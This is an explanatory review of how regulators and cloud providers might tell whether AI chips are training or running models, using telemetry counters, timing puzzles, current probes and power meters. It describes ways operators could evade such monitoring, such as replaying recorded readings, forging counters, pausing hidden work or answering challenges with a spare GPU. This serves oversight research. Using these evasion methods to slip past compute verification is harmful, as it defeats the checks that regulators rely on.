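# Inferring what an AI chip is running from its telemetry and physical emissions

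## What a chip does during training and inference, and who needs to know

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, and most published measurements come from them. A working accelerator draws power, heats up, fills its memory and exchanges data with other chips in a pattern that depends on the job. Some of this pattern appears in telemetry, the readings that a chip and its software report. Some can also be detected through side channels, which are physical or timing effects that unintentionally reveal something about a computation. Researchers try to infer from these traces whether a chip is training a model or only running one, how much arithmetic it has done, and even how the model is built. The main motive is regulation. Several rules on AI depend on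 how much computation goes into training a model, and a regulator who cannot tell what the chips are doing must rely on what the developer reports.

### Training

A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts them in small steps. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of examples through the network's layers and gets a prediction for each. The backward pass starts from the errors in those predictions and goes back through the layers, computing a gradient for every weight, which is how much a small change in that weight would change the error. The optimizer update then uses the gradients to change the weights. A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times.

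The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the forward pass, a typical layer performs one matrix multiplication, of its input by its weights. The backward pass requires two, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the input, which the preceding layer needs for its own backward pass. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sampled each GPU's power ten times a second in 1,788 training-type runs. In these recordings, the forward pass appears as a short interval of high power, and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven one. When the software saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model on disk), computation largely pauses and power falls close to the level of an active but unoccupied GPU. The weight update mostly moves data and does little arithmetic, so one would expect power to dip briefly while the memory stays busy.

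Training also needs more memory than running the same model. With the usual Adam family of optimizers, training stores four numbers for each weight (the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages), while inference stores only the weight. During training, the chip must also hold the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

Chips also exchange data during training. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples, and all of them average their gradients before the update. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per gradient, each copy contributes 140 gigabytes per step. Every chip has to wait for the exchange, so the whole cluster pauses and resumes together. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload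 Power Profiles*, adapted Llama 2 70B, an open language model, on 8 to 64 NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPUs. Power swung up and down as computation alternated with communication, and the swings grew more pronounced as they added machines. An idle H100 in their laboratory drew 72.5 watts, against a limit of 700, which leaves room for large swings.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Training from scratch starts with random weights, while fine-tuning takes a trained model and trains it further, usually on much less data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the chip does the same work in each step as it does when training from scratch, and only the length of the run differs.

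Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The forward pass still runs through the entire model. The backward pass still has to carry the error back through the frozen layers, but it can skip the second multiplication there, because nobody will update those weights. If F is the arithmetic of one forward pass, a full fine-tuning step costs about 3F. By the formulas of Wang and colleagues, a LoRA step comes to about 2F when the texts are short and the added weights few. (The saving shrinks with long texts, since the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, attention, still needs both multiplications.)

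LoRA also removes most of the memory needed for gradients and running averages, and most of the gradient traffic. That should make the training harder to notice, though how much harder depends on the engineering. The run that Vercellino and colleagues measured used LoRA, yet the stop-and-go pattern was easy to see. That run spread the model's state over all the GPUs and moved some of it to the host computers' memory, which lowers memory use on each GPU but forces constant transfers.

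### Inference

Inference means using a finished model, and it involves only forward passes. In a language model, these come in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes all the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the prompt at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with another forward pass for each. The chip keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier tokens every time.

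Prefill and decode load different parts of the chip. In prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens, so the arithmetic units stay busy and their speed is the limit. In decode, the chip must fetch the weights and the growing cache again to produce each request's next token, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the arithmetic units. *The Cost of Context* (2026) reports that prefill draws a lot of power for a short time, while decode draws less over many steps. On a lightly loaded chip, the difference is visible in a plot of power over time. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) plots an H100 that receives one request every four seconds. Its power jumps when a request arrives, stays at a plateau through decode and drops when the answer is complete.

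Inference, like training, can have a regular rhythm. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests tended to finish and be replaced together, so power rose and fell with a regular period. Under continuous load, power did not show the deep drop of a training checkpoint, but sparse or bursty traffic can produce deep drops as well. Some services also run prefill and decode on separate pools of GPUs, an arrangement that *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) models in detail. A chip that does only prefill should show sustained heavy arithmetic without the quieter stretches of decode, and so look more like training than an ordinary inference chip does. Training can also look like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then trains on the graded results, so long stretches of a training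 run are actual inference.

A chip's power level is weak evidence of whether it is training or running inference. Larger models and batches raise power only until the chip reaches its limit, after which extra work takes more time instead of more watts. Total energy is also hard to interpret from outside. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that training must use about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, because of the backward pass, and that no disguise can remove this difference. This is physically sound when the passes are otherwise alike, but an outside observer rarely knows the number of tokens, and the energy of inference varies by far more than a factor of three. Wang and colleagues found that energy per generated token fell 17- to 72-fold as the number of simultaneous requests went from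 1 to 256. Memory use is also weak evidence, since the software that serves models often reserves most of a chip's memory at the start, whether it needs it or not.

Training and inference differ most sharply in the traffic between chips, at least for large runs. During inference, chips that share one copy of a model must still communicate, but separate copies don't need to, and a generated token takes up only a few bytes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose using this difference by wiring chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and links to the outside that can carry tokens but not gradients.

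### Who needs to know

Laws use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of how capable and risky it may be. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that such rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

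Verifying compliance with proposed treaties would take more information about what chips are running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Its monitoring of chips begins with distinguishing inference on existing models from training new ones. A thousand H100s running at their peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second would reach 10^24 in about twelve days. At 40 percent of peak, a more realistic rate, they would take a month.

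*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early detailed scheme that covers reporting duties, bans, and conditional approval. It assumes that the monitored party will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply, which is why disguise matters so much in this field. Chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, and inspectors check these against a record of the training. Readings of power or utilisation are much less intrusive because they expose neither weights nor data, but they are also weaker evidence. Scher and Thiergart, who consider cheating by governments, thought it "likely difficult" to classify workloads from such readings alone. They thought it more feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the code and can use it to collect correctly labelled examples.

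Cloud companies have their own reasons to know what their customers run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US export rule in force since November 19, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold in the rule's own unit of performance, which converts to roughly 760 H100s. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt, so whether a licence is needed can depend on what the chips are running. The rule requires due diligence on customers but does not mention power readings as a way to meet that requirement.

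### Tenants and operators

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two parties that might want to mislead a verifier, meaning whoever must establish what the chips do without taking anyone's word for it.

A tenant renting time on someone else's chips controls its own programs but not the host computer's operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, or the hardware. The cloud provider acts as verifier and takes the readings itself, so the tenant can deceive it only by changing the work, whether by slowing it down, mixing in inference, or imitating another program. A tenant can also divide a training run among several providers so that each sees only a part below the reporting threshold. Catching that depends on every provider recognising training on its own machines.

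An operator owns or runs the hardware and controls all the software on it, and the verifier is an outsider such as a regulator or a foreign government. The operator can do everything a tenant can, and can also tamper with the readings. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), anyone with privileged control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's GPUs, and even the H100 has no sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware, not yet built, that prevents an operator from switching off or faking the readings. The result of any test that disguises the workload but leaves the telemetry intact applies directly to tenants, but it applies to operators only if that hardware exists and works.

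### Four questions

The same power trace may serve several purposes, and success at one says little about the others.

The most common question is which class of work a chip is doing: training, fine-tuning, inference, something unrelated to AI, or nothing. To answer it, the verifier needs examples of each class for comparison, but no help from the operator.

A narrower question is whether the work matches a declaration, the operator's statement of what its chips are running. If the operator declares inference with a particular model on particular hardware, the verifier can calculate or measure the expected pattern and check for departures from it. Having a single expected pattern makes the check easier, but a small amount of forbidden work may go undetected within a large amount of declared work.

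*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into checking the declared uses of chips and ruling out undeclared ones. For the second task, it suggests, among other methods, adding up the computation in the declared work and comparing it with a total estimated from sensors such as power meters. A gap between the two totals would point to undeclared computation, even if nobody could tell what kind of work it was.

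Finally, an observer may try to recover the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. A verifier could use this information to check a declaration, but a competitor or spy could use it to steal the design. Baker and colleagues hold that any acceptable scheme must protect models, data and code, so a signal detailed enough to reveal the architecture is also a liability.

### How to read a detector's score

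Suppose a detector sorts telemetry samples into three classes, with the invented results below. The first three rows contain 1,000 samples from kinds of work included in the examples used to fit the detector. The last row contains training disguised in a way that those examples did not include.

| Actual work | Labelled training | Labelled inference | Labelled non-AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
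| Training | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| Inference | 14 | 780 | 6 | 800 |
| Non-AI | 4 | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| Training, new disguise | 55 | 40 | 5 | 100 |

The detection rate, also known as recall, is the share of real training samples that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted samples that it wrongly flags, here 18 of 900 (14 + 4), or 2 percent. A verifier can change how suspicious a sample must look before the detector raises an alarm, but this usually improves one rate only by worsening the other, so neither means much alone. Permitted work is so much more common than training that, even with this low false-alarm rate, 18 of the 108 alarms in the first three rows are false, or one in six.

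Overall accuracy is 93 percent (930 correct labels out of 1,000), but this overstates how well the detector handles non-AI work, because most samples are inference, which it labels well. It misses 40 percent of the non-AI work. The macro-averaged F1 score corrects for this by weighting the three classes equally, whatever their size. A class's F1 score is twice its number of correct labels, divided by that doubled number plus all the errors involving the class, both samples missed and samples wrongly included. For training, this gives 180 / (180 + 10 + 18), or 0.87. Inference scores 0.96 and non-AI work 0.71, so the macro average is 0.85.

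The last row is a held-out test, which uses a model, chip or disguise that the designers did not use to fit the detector. Detection falls from 90 to 55 percent. This number is more relevant to a verifier, because an operator who wants to cheat will not pick a disguise from the published examples. The designers also need to hold out whole runs. Two samples taken a few seconds apart from the same run are nearly identical, so if one is used for fitting and the other for testing, the score mostly measures how well the detector memorized the run. Rahman and Tajdari keep all samples from a run in either the fitting set or the test set. In their harder tests, they withhold from fitting every run from one GPU model, or every run that uses one family of disguise.

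## Choosing which signal to measure, and whether it can be trusted

A verifier can measure a GPU's activity at several points, from counters inside the chip to the electricity meter of the building. Readings from inside the chip are the most detailed, but they reach the verifier through software that the operator may control. Sensors outside the chip avoid that software, but they measure fewer things, and someone has to install and guard them. The table below starts inside the chip and moves outwards.

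| Instrument | Sampling rate | What it measures | What it misses | Burden on the work | Access needed | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiler counters | Once for each routine the GPU runs | Operations and memory traffic in each routine | Activity outside the profiled stretch | Running time rises 13- to 54-fold | Profiling rights on the host computer | Anyone with full control of the host |
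| NVML counters | Usually once a second | Utilisation, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds, traffic to the host | Individual operations and brief events | None measurable | Monitoring software on the host | Anyone with full control of the host |
| Timing and memory probes | Continuous, or about once a minute at random | Whether computing or memory capacity is free | What kind of work is using the rest | Slight to heavy; the memory test also reserves most of the memory | Permission to run code on the GPU | An operator with a spare GPU of the same model |
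| Current probe on one GPU | Up to millions of times a second | Rapid changes in current | Average power, memory use, data traffic | None | Physical access to the server | Anyone who can reach the probe or the wiring |
| Antenna | Depends on the receiver, often millions of times a second | Electromagnetic emissions | Signals lost in the noise of other machines | None | A place near the machine | Anyone who can shield the machine or add noise |
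| Rack or building meter | Several times a second to once every 15 minutes | Total power | Which chip is doing what | None | The electrical supply | An operator with batteries, generators or other loads |

### Counters inside the chip

A GPU program consists of many short routines called kernels, each of which might do one matrix multiplication. While a kernel runs, hardware counters can record how many operations it performs and how many bytes it loads. Programmers read these counters with a profiler, such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, to find out why their code is slow.

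*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the profiler for oversight. The arithmetic in a matrix multiplication depends on the size of the matrices, so the profiler's counts give some information about the model's size. The *Wave* code repository includes tests of this on three GPUs, including the H100. When an operator claims that a model has at least a certain size, the checker searches for a smaller model that would produce the same counts and rejects the claim if it finds one. The tests use true claims, set 25 percent below the model's real size, and false ones, set 25 percent above it. They also include an attack that splits layers into smaller multiplications to make a large model look small.

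Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave* used 24 counters per kernel to tell families of inference work apart, with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. That task differs from both checking a claimed size and detecting training, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the same counters would expose a training run. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so an hour's work takes 13 to 54 hours. Much of the delay is inherent in the method, because the hardware can count only a few kinds of event at once and the profiler normally repeats each kernel until it has counted them all. A verifier could profile short samples instead, but an operator who knew when the sampling took place could run permitted work during it.

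Dedicated circuits could remove most of the delay by working alongside the computation. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes adding counters to each of the GPU's processing units, plus a small checker that compares the counts with stored reference values. These circuits would have to be built into new chips, so they can't be used on GPUs already in data centres.

NVML counters are much easier to read. NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, is a software interface that comes with NVIDIA's drivers. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of its values once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the connection to the host computer. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides them.

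These values are coarse. "GPU utilisation" is the share of time when at least one kernel was running, so it can read 100 percent while most of the arithmetic units are idle. The nine values also leave out traffic over NVLink, the direct link between GPUs, even though gradient exchange is one of the clearest signs of large-scale training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest adding NVLink traffic and the activity of the tensor cores (the circuits that multiply matrices), both of which another NVIDIA tool reports.

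Even a power reading that nobody has tampered with may be inaccurate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's documentation states an accuracy for power readings (±5 percent) only for two chip generations from the early 2010s. The documentation states none for the energy counter of the A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power readings of one desktop GPU against a smart plug during 49 workloads. A smart plug measures the power drawn by the whole computer, so it can reveal large errors in the GPU's reading but not errors of a few percent.

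### Puzzles that reveal whether a GPU is busy

Monfared and colleagues consider the hardest case, in which the verifier can trust neither the host computer nor the GPU, so it can't rely on any counter. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the reply with its own clock. If the GPU is doing other work, the two jobs compete for the same circuits and the reply comes late. A prompt and correct reply shows that the necessary capacity was free. They built four such probes, each loading a different part of the chip.

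The first is a proof of work, similar to the one used in Bitcoin mining. The GPU tries one input after another until a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number, gives a result below a target. This hash needs a lot of memory, so computing it loads the memory as well as the general-purpose arithmetic units. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the GPU makes R attempts a second, a solution takes 1/(Rp) seconds on average. Individual times vary widely because they follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean.

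The verifier therefore has to add up many solution times before drawing a conclusion. If it accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly failing a GPU that works at exactly the agreed rate, then by the formula of Monfared and colleagues, a GPU fails a 20-puzzle test only when the puzzles take at least 39 percent longer than expected. A GPU using a quarter of its capacity for a hidden job would pass that test more often than not. With 300 puzzles the margin shrinks to about 10 percent, but the test takes 15 times as long.

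A verifiable delay function doesn't depend on luck. The GPU squares a large number, keeps the remainder after dividing by another large number, and repeats this many times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a chain of squarings can't be split across extra processors to finish sooner. The GPU also produces a short proof, which the verifier can check without redoing the squarings. Running many chains side by side keeps the general-purpose arithmetic units busy, and the timings are far more consistent than with the guessing game.

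AI work runs mostly on the tensor cores, so another probe makes the GPU multiply large random matrices until a hash of the result falls below a target. In the H100 experiments the matrices had 32,768 rows and columns, so each product took about 70 trillion operations, or at least 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak rate. The verifier checks a product by multiplying the matrices by a random vector and comparing the results, which takes far less computation than repeating the full multiplication. Each comparison misses a wrong product at most half the time, so five comparisons all miss it at most once in 32.

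The last probe tests memory. The verifier fills most of the GPU's memory with random data that the operator can't compress. At random moments, on average once a minute, it asks for a hash that depends on these data and on a fresh random number. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch them over the slower PCIe connection. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, this delayed the reply by more than 350 milliseconds, and the reply times with and without the move did not overlap.

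Monfared and colleagues ran the probes alongside language models that were generating text. They tested the guessing game and the delay function on a T4, a small inference GPU from 2018, and the other two probes on an H100. Larger models generally caused longer delays. When they loaded a 72-billion-weight model alongside the memory test, the two did not both fit in the GPU's memory, so part of the test's random data spilled into the host's memory and the reply came visibly late.

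The experiments show that the probes respond to other work on the chip, but all of that work was inference, so the experiments don't show whether the probes can recognise training. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for an alarm and measured no error rates. Overhead varied widely between probes. Three of them compute continuously, which raised power and memory use, and the guessing game and the delay function noticeably slowed the language models. The memory test used almost no extra power or time, but it left only 20 of the H100's 80 gigabytes for real work, so it seems best suited to chips that the operator declares idle.

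All four probes still run on the operator's hardware. The verifier times the replies itself, so the operator can't fake a fast one, but the operator can send the puzzle to another machine. Monfared and colleagues try to limit this by using the slight differences in how GPU models round numbers to detect a reply from the wrong model. Two GPUs of the same model round identically, though, and they acknowledge that an identical GPU could solve the puzzle. An operator could use an unregistered H100 to answer while the registered one trains. Challenging all registered GPUs at once would force the operator to keep a spare for each, but then the verifier needs a reliable count of the operator's chips.

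The operator might also pause the hidden work whenever a puzzle arrives. Continuous puzzles prevent this but impose a permanent load. The memory test makes pausing difficult as a way to evade detection, even when challenges are rare, because the data must already be in memory when a challenge arrives.

### Sensors outside the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in the supply cable of one H200, a data-centre GPU closely related to the H100. They used a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the changing magnetic field around a wire, and recorded 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time. The coil responds only to variations in current above 34 Hz, so it can't measure average power.

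Most of the useful signal lay below 20 kilohertz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing. The detector worked almost as well with only one sample in every 256, or about 39,000 samples a second. That is a lower rate than an audio CD's, so a verifier could probably use a much cheaper recorder. Placing the coil is a practical obstacle, because the H200 in the experiment was a plug-in card with its own cable, while many training servers use GPU modules that draw power from a shared board.

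An antenna can pick up a GPU's emissions without touching the machine. Researchers have used these emissions to flag covert cryptocurrency mining and, in attacks, to recover a model's architecture. In a data centre, the antenna would also pick up emissions from neighbouring machines, and an operator could shield the GPU or add noise.

A meter on the rack or building is easier to install, and most facilities already have one. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for rough detection of large computing facilities, but not for identifying what they do. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, and a climate simulation could draw just as much. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training. An operator can also change the meter's reading with batteries, generators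 or unrelated equipment.

### Forged and replayed readings

Detectors that use NVML values and those that use the current in a supply cable both reach at least 97 percent accuracy on undisguised work. The choice between the two signals therefore depends more on who can tamper with them than on how much information they carry.

Firmware, the low-level software on the GPU, reads power from a sensor on the GPU's circuit board. The driver on the host computer passes the reading to a monitoring program, which sends it to the verifier. An operator who controls the host can forge readings that nobody measured, or record genuine readings during permitted inference and replay them while the GPU trains. Gargiulo and Kulp argue that improving the classifier can't solve this problem, because a replayed recording of inference does look like inference.

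Even a cloud provider can't always trust the readings from its own GPUs. When it assigns a whole GPU to a customer's virtual machine, the driver often runs inside the virtual machine, so the customer may control the NVML readings. The provider would then need a separate route to the GPU, such as the server's management hardware.

Rahman and Tajdari call for three protections, each against a different kind of tampering:

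- **A tamper-resistant read path.** The monitor must get its values from a source that the operator can't alter, such as a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware. Otherwise the operator can replace a value before the monitor receives it.
- **Signed readings with protection against replay.** The GPU signs its readings with a secret key in its hardware, so nobody can change them on the way. The verifier also sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use, which the GPU must include in the signed message. An old recording contains the wrong number.
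- **Secure boot of the monitor.** The machine must prove that it started the approved monitoring program, including the classifier itself. Otherwise the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

The protections depend on each other. Signing is of little use without a protected read path, because a valid signature on a false value proves only that the value arrived unchanged. Even together, these protections cover a reading only after the sensor has taken it. Someone who alters the sensor's circuit on the board can still change the measured power, so verifiers would also need seals or inspections.

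### What NVIDIA's attestation proves today

Some of the necessary parts already exist. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs support attestation, a cryptographic procedure that proves a chip's identity and which firmware it is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how it works. Each GPU has a unique secret permanently set in its hardware during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it derives a signing key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, which are short digital fingerprints of the code. It then signs a report that identifies the firmware and driver, and the verifier compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

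NVIDIA presents attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything the procedure can confirm: the hardware model and a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether the certificates are valid, whether the measurements match, whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging functions are off. The procedure also confirms that the report contains the verifier's nonce, which rules out an old report. None of the entries covers utilisation, power, memory use or the kind of work on the chip.

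Attestation doesn't fully cover the software that delivers the readings either. An answer to *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on NVIDIA's developer forum explains that the GPU signs measurements of its firmware, including firmware that the driver loads onto it. The procedure does not directly check the kernel driver, which runs on the host and passes on the NVML values. A GPU could therefore pass attestation while a modified driver reports false power readings.

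The host can have its own attestation. In confidential computing, a customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine, and the processor can attest to the software in it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this mode encrypts data and model weights in memory and on the connections between chips, so that the machine's operator can't read or alter the customer's work. A regulator instead needs protection against an operator who wants to hide the work, and confidential computing could make hiding it easier. Monfared and colleagues add that researchers have broken such protections at low cost, and that NVIDIA explicitly says its own version isn't meant to withstand advanced physical attacks.

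The remaining step is for the GPU to include its counter readings in the reports it already signs. This would take new firmware at least, and possibly new hardware. Ansari considers existing performance counters the cheapest basis for governance but also the weakest against a hostile operator, because firmware can access them and NVIDIA built them for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built metering on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Even if work had begun in April 2026, the verifier would have to wait until between late 2031 and 2034.

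### Trading detail for independence

External sensors could be in place sooner, and the operator can't falsify their readings with software alone. To change the current in a cable, the operator has to either change what the GPU does, which slows it down, or tamper with the equipment, which requires physical access. But nobody can read memory use or utilisation from a supply cable. The verifier also has to protect the sensor and its data from the same kinds of interference that make NVML readings unreliable, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require a continuous presence on site.

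The operator has reason to distrust the sensor as well. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover model weights and even users' text. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that rival states will not trust any chip the other side made, including GPUs with built-in monitors and the electronics in an external sensor. The design therefore relies on guards and inspections, and its sensors for stray radio signals and sound send the verifier only an alarm. A current probe could work under the same restriction if it ran the classifier on site and reported only the result.

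Cankaya doubts that any such reading would be enough. A verifier who knew how much computation went into training and how much into inference would still learn little about whether a state is secretly developing or using a forbidden model. Cankaya would copy the network traffic between machines, give the verifier only cryptographic fingerprints of it, and later check random samples by repeating the computation. This gives much stronger evidence than a power trace but requires far more equipment and cooperation.

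A verifier could combine internal and external readings. If the NVML values show steady inference while the supply current keeps dipping, one of the two is wrong. This check works only if both instruments can detect the same changes. NVML values taken once a second show only slow changes, while Gargiulo and Kulp's coil responds only to fast ones. A Hall-effect sensor would detect the slow changes too, because it also measures steady currents.

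Rahman plans to test a set of such sensors. In a project description on Manifund, a website for funding research, Rahman acknowledges that weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries or the host's operating system could let an evader insert false readings. The budget includes $5,400 for six consumer GPUs and about $1,260 for the sensors and the electronics to read them. The sensors would include Hall-effect sensors, a Rogowski coil, thermometers, a thermal camera and microphones, one of them ultrasonic. Once the hardware is running, Rahman plans to run the machine-learning experiments from the telemetry project's code repository, plus new ones.

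## Building a classifier that separates training, inference and other work

Every instrument a verifier might use produces a stream of numbers, from which the verifier must infer what kind of computation the chip is running. This is easiest when the operator isn't disguising the workload. A method that fails even then is unlikely to catch an operator who is disguising it.

A fixed rule would be the easiest solution. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, the documentation of a monitoring tool for a GPU cluster, lists several. If a GPU's tensor cores are active at least 50 percent of the time and its processing units at least 60 percent, the tool labels the work "tensor-heavy compute", which the documentation explains as deep-learning training or large-scale inference. That is good enough for finding wasted GPUs, but it gives the same label to the two classes that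 a regulator most wants to separate.

Other simple measures, such as arithmetic intensity (the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory), have the same weakness. Rahman and Tajdari measured the range of intensities that training covers on an H100, then tried 286 configurations of other work, nearly all of it inference. Of these, 101 fell inside the training range. Image-recognition models fell inside it when batches were large enough, and language-model prefill matched training almost exactly.

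Average power doesn't reliably distinguish workloads either. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two programs on an AMD data-centre GPU. A small Llama language model repeatedly pushed the chip briefly above its rated power, while a physics simulation left it near idle most of the time, with occasional large bursts. They concluded that no single figure, whether average, median or peak, can describe such programs, so they recorded how often power fell into each of many ranges. Setting thresholds by hand is impractical when a description needs dozens of numbers, so researchers fit a classifier to labelled examples.

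### Supercomputer jobs and covert mining

Researchers were identifying programs from power and hardware readings before anyone proposed using such readings to regulate AI. Supercomputer centres wanted to catch misuse, such as researchers mining cryptocurrency on a publicly funded machine in 2014. For *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) attached one power sensor to a rack of 36 computers without GPUs and ran each of a dozen scientific test programs 50 times. Their classifier used about eight seconds of readings at a time. It identified three demanding programs without error, but recognised only 3 percent of the samples from another program, whose current showed no distinctive pattern. Accuracy fell when they added other programs' readings to imitate a shared rack.

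*Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that used the CPU's hardware performance counters (HPC) to detect mining programs on two laptops. It separated mining from tasks such as video calls, games and simulations with at least 99.9 percent accuracy, and worked nearly as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty. It also recognised Bitcoin-mining programs it had not been trained on, because all such programs have to repeat the same calculation. But a profile from one processor was useless on a different model of processor.

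Classifiers began to use GPU readings with a public dataset from MIT. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) labelled 3,430 jobs that trained neural networks of 26 designs. Their best classifier identified the correct design 93 percent of the time from one minute of seven GPU readings, including utilisation, memory use and power. This result shows that even slow, coarse readings contain a lot of information about the program, but not that they can separate training from inference, because all the jobs were training.

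### From recordings to labels

All these studies follow much the same procedure. The verifier first runs known programs and records the readings, so it knows the correct label for each recording. The classifier learns what inference or scientific computing looks like only from these programs, so the choice of programs matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

The verifier then cuts each recording into windows, typically of 5 to 60 seconds, and gives every window the label of its run. Short windows allow a quicker alarm but may miss slow patterns. The labels can also be misleading. A training job starts by loading software and data, and a window from that stage looks much like the start of any other job. In Tang and colleagues' data, the same method reached 93 percent on a minute from the middle of a job but only 82 percent on the first minute.

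Next, the verifier reduces each window to a list of features, which are numbers that summarise it. Level features measure amounts, such as average power or peak memory use. Rhythm features describe how the readings change over time. A common one is autocorrelation, which compares a signal with a copy of itself shifted in time. If power peaks every ten seconds, the autocorrelation is high at a shift of ten seconds because the peaks line up.

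An algorithm then finds combinations of features that separate the labels. In most of the studies here, a random forest gives the best or nearly best results. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each fitted to a random selection of the examples and features. Each tree assigns a label by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether memory use varies by more than 2 percent. The forest outputs the most common label among its trees, and the share of trees that assigned that label serves as a confidence score.

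More complex methods have shown little advantage on datasets of this size. On the middle minute of Tang and colleagues' jobs, the best neural network was about one percentage point worse than the forest. The verifier can adjust the detector without refitting it by changing the score that triggers an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training can set a low threshold, while a cloud provider that doesn't want to bother customers can set a higher one.

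Finally, the verifier tests the classifier on recordings held out from fitting. The result can depend heavily on which recordings the verifier holds out.

### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari applied this procedure to the nine NVML counters. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data-centre GPU with 192. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 something else, including scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idling. The training jobs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights spread over several GPUs.

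Each window gives 166 features. Of these, 117 are summary statistics such as the average, the highest value and the spread, with 13 for each counter. Most of the other 49 describe patterns over time: the autocorrelation of utilisation, power and memory use at lags of 1 to 20 seconds, regular cycles in power, how fast memory use grows and when it levels off, and how often the GPU switches between busy and idle.

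With one reading a second, the detector can't follow a rhythm faster than one cycle every two seconds. Many training steps are shorter than that, so it can't rely on tracking each forward pass, backward pass and update. It has to use slower patterns, such as pauses for checkpoints, and indirect effects, such as the steadiness of the load.

The version meant for practical use has two stages. The first uses all the features to separate AI from non-AI work, because memory use and power help there. The second separates training from inference without most of the level features. Otherwise, the classifier might memorise that the training examples happened to use more memory than the inference examples, and an operator could fool it by changing how much memory a workload uses.

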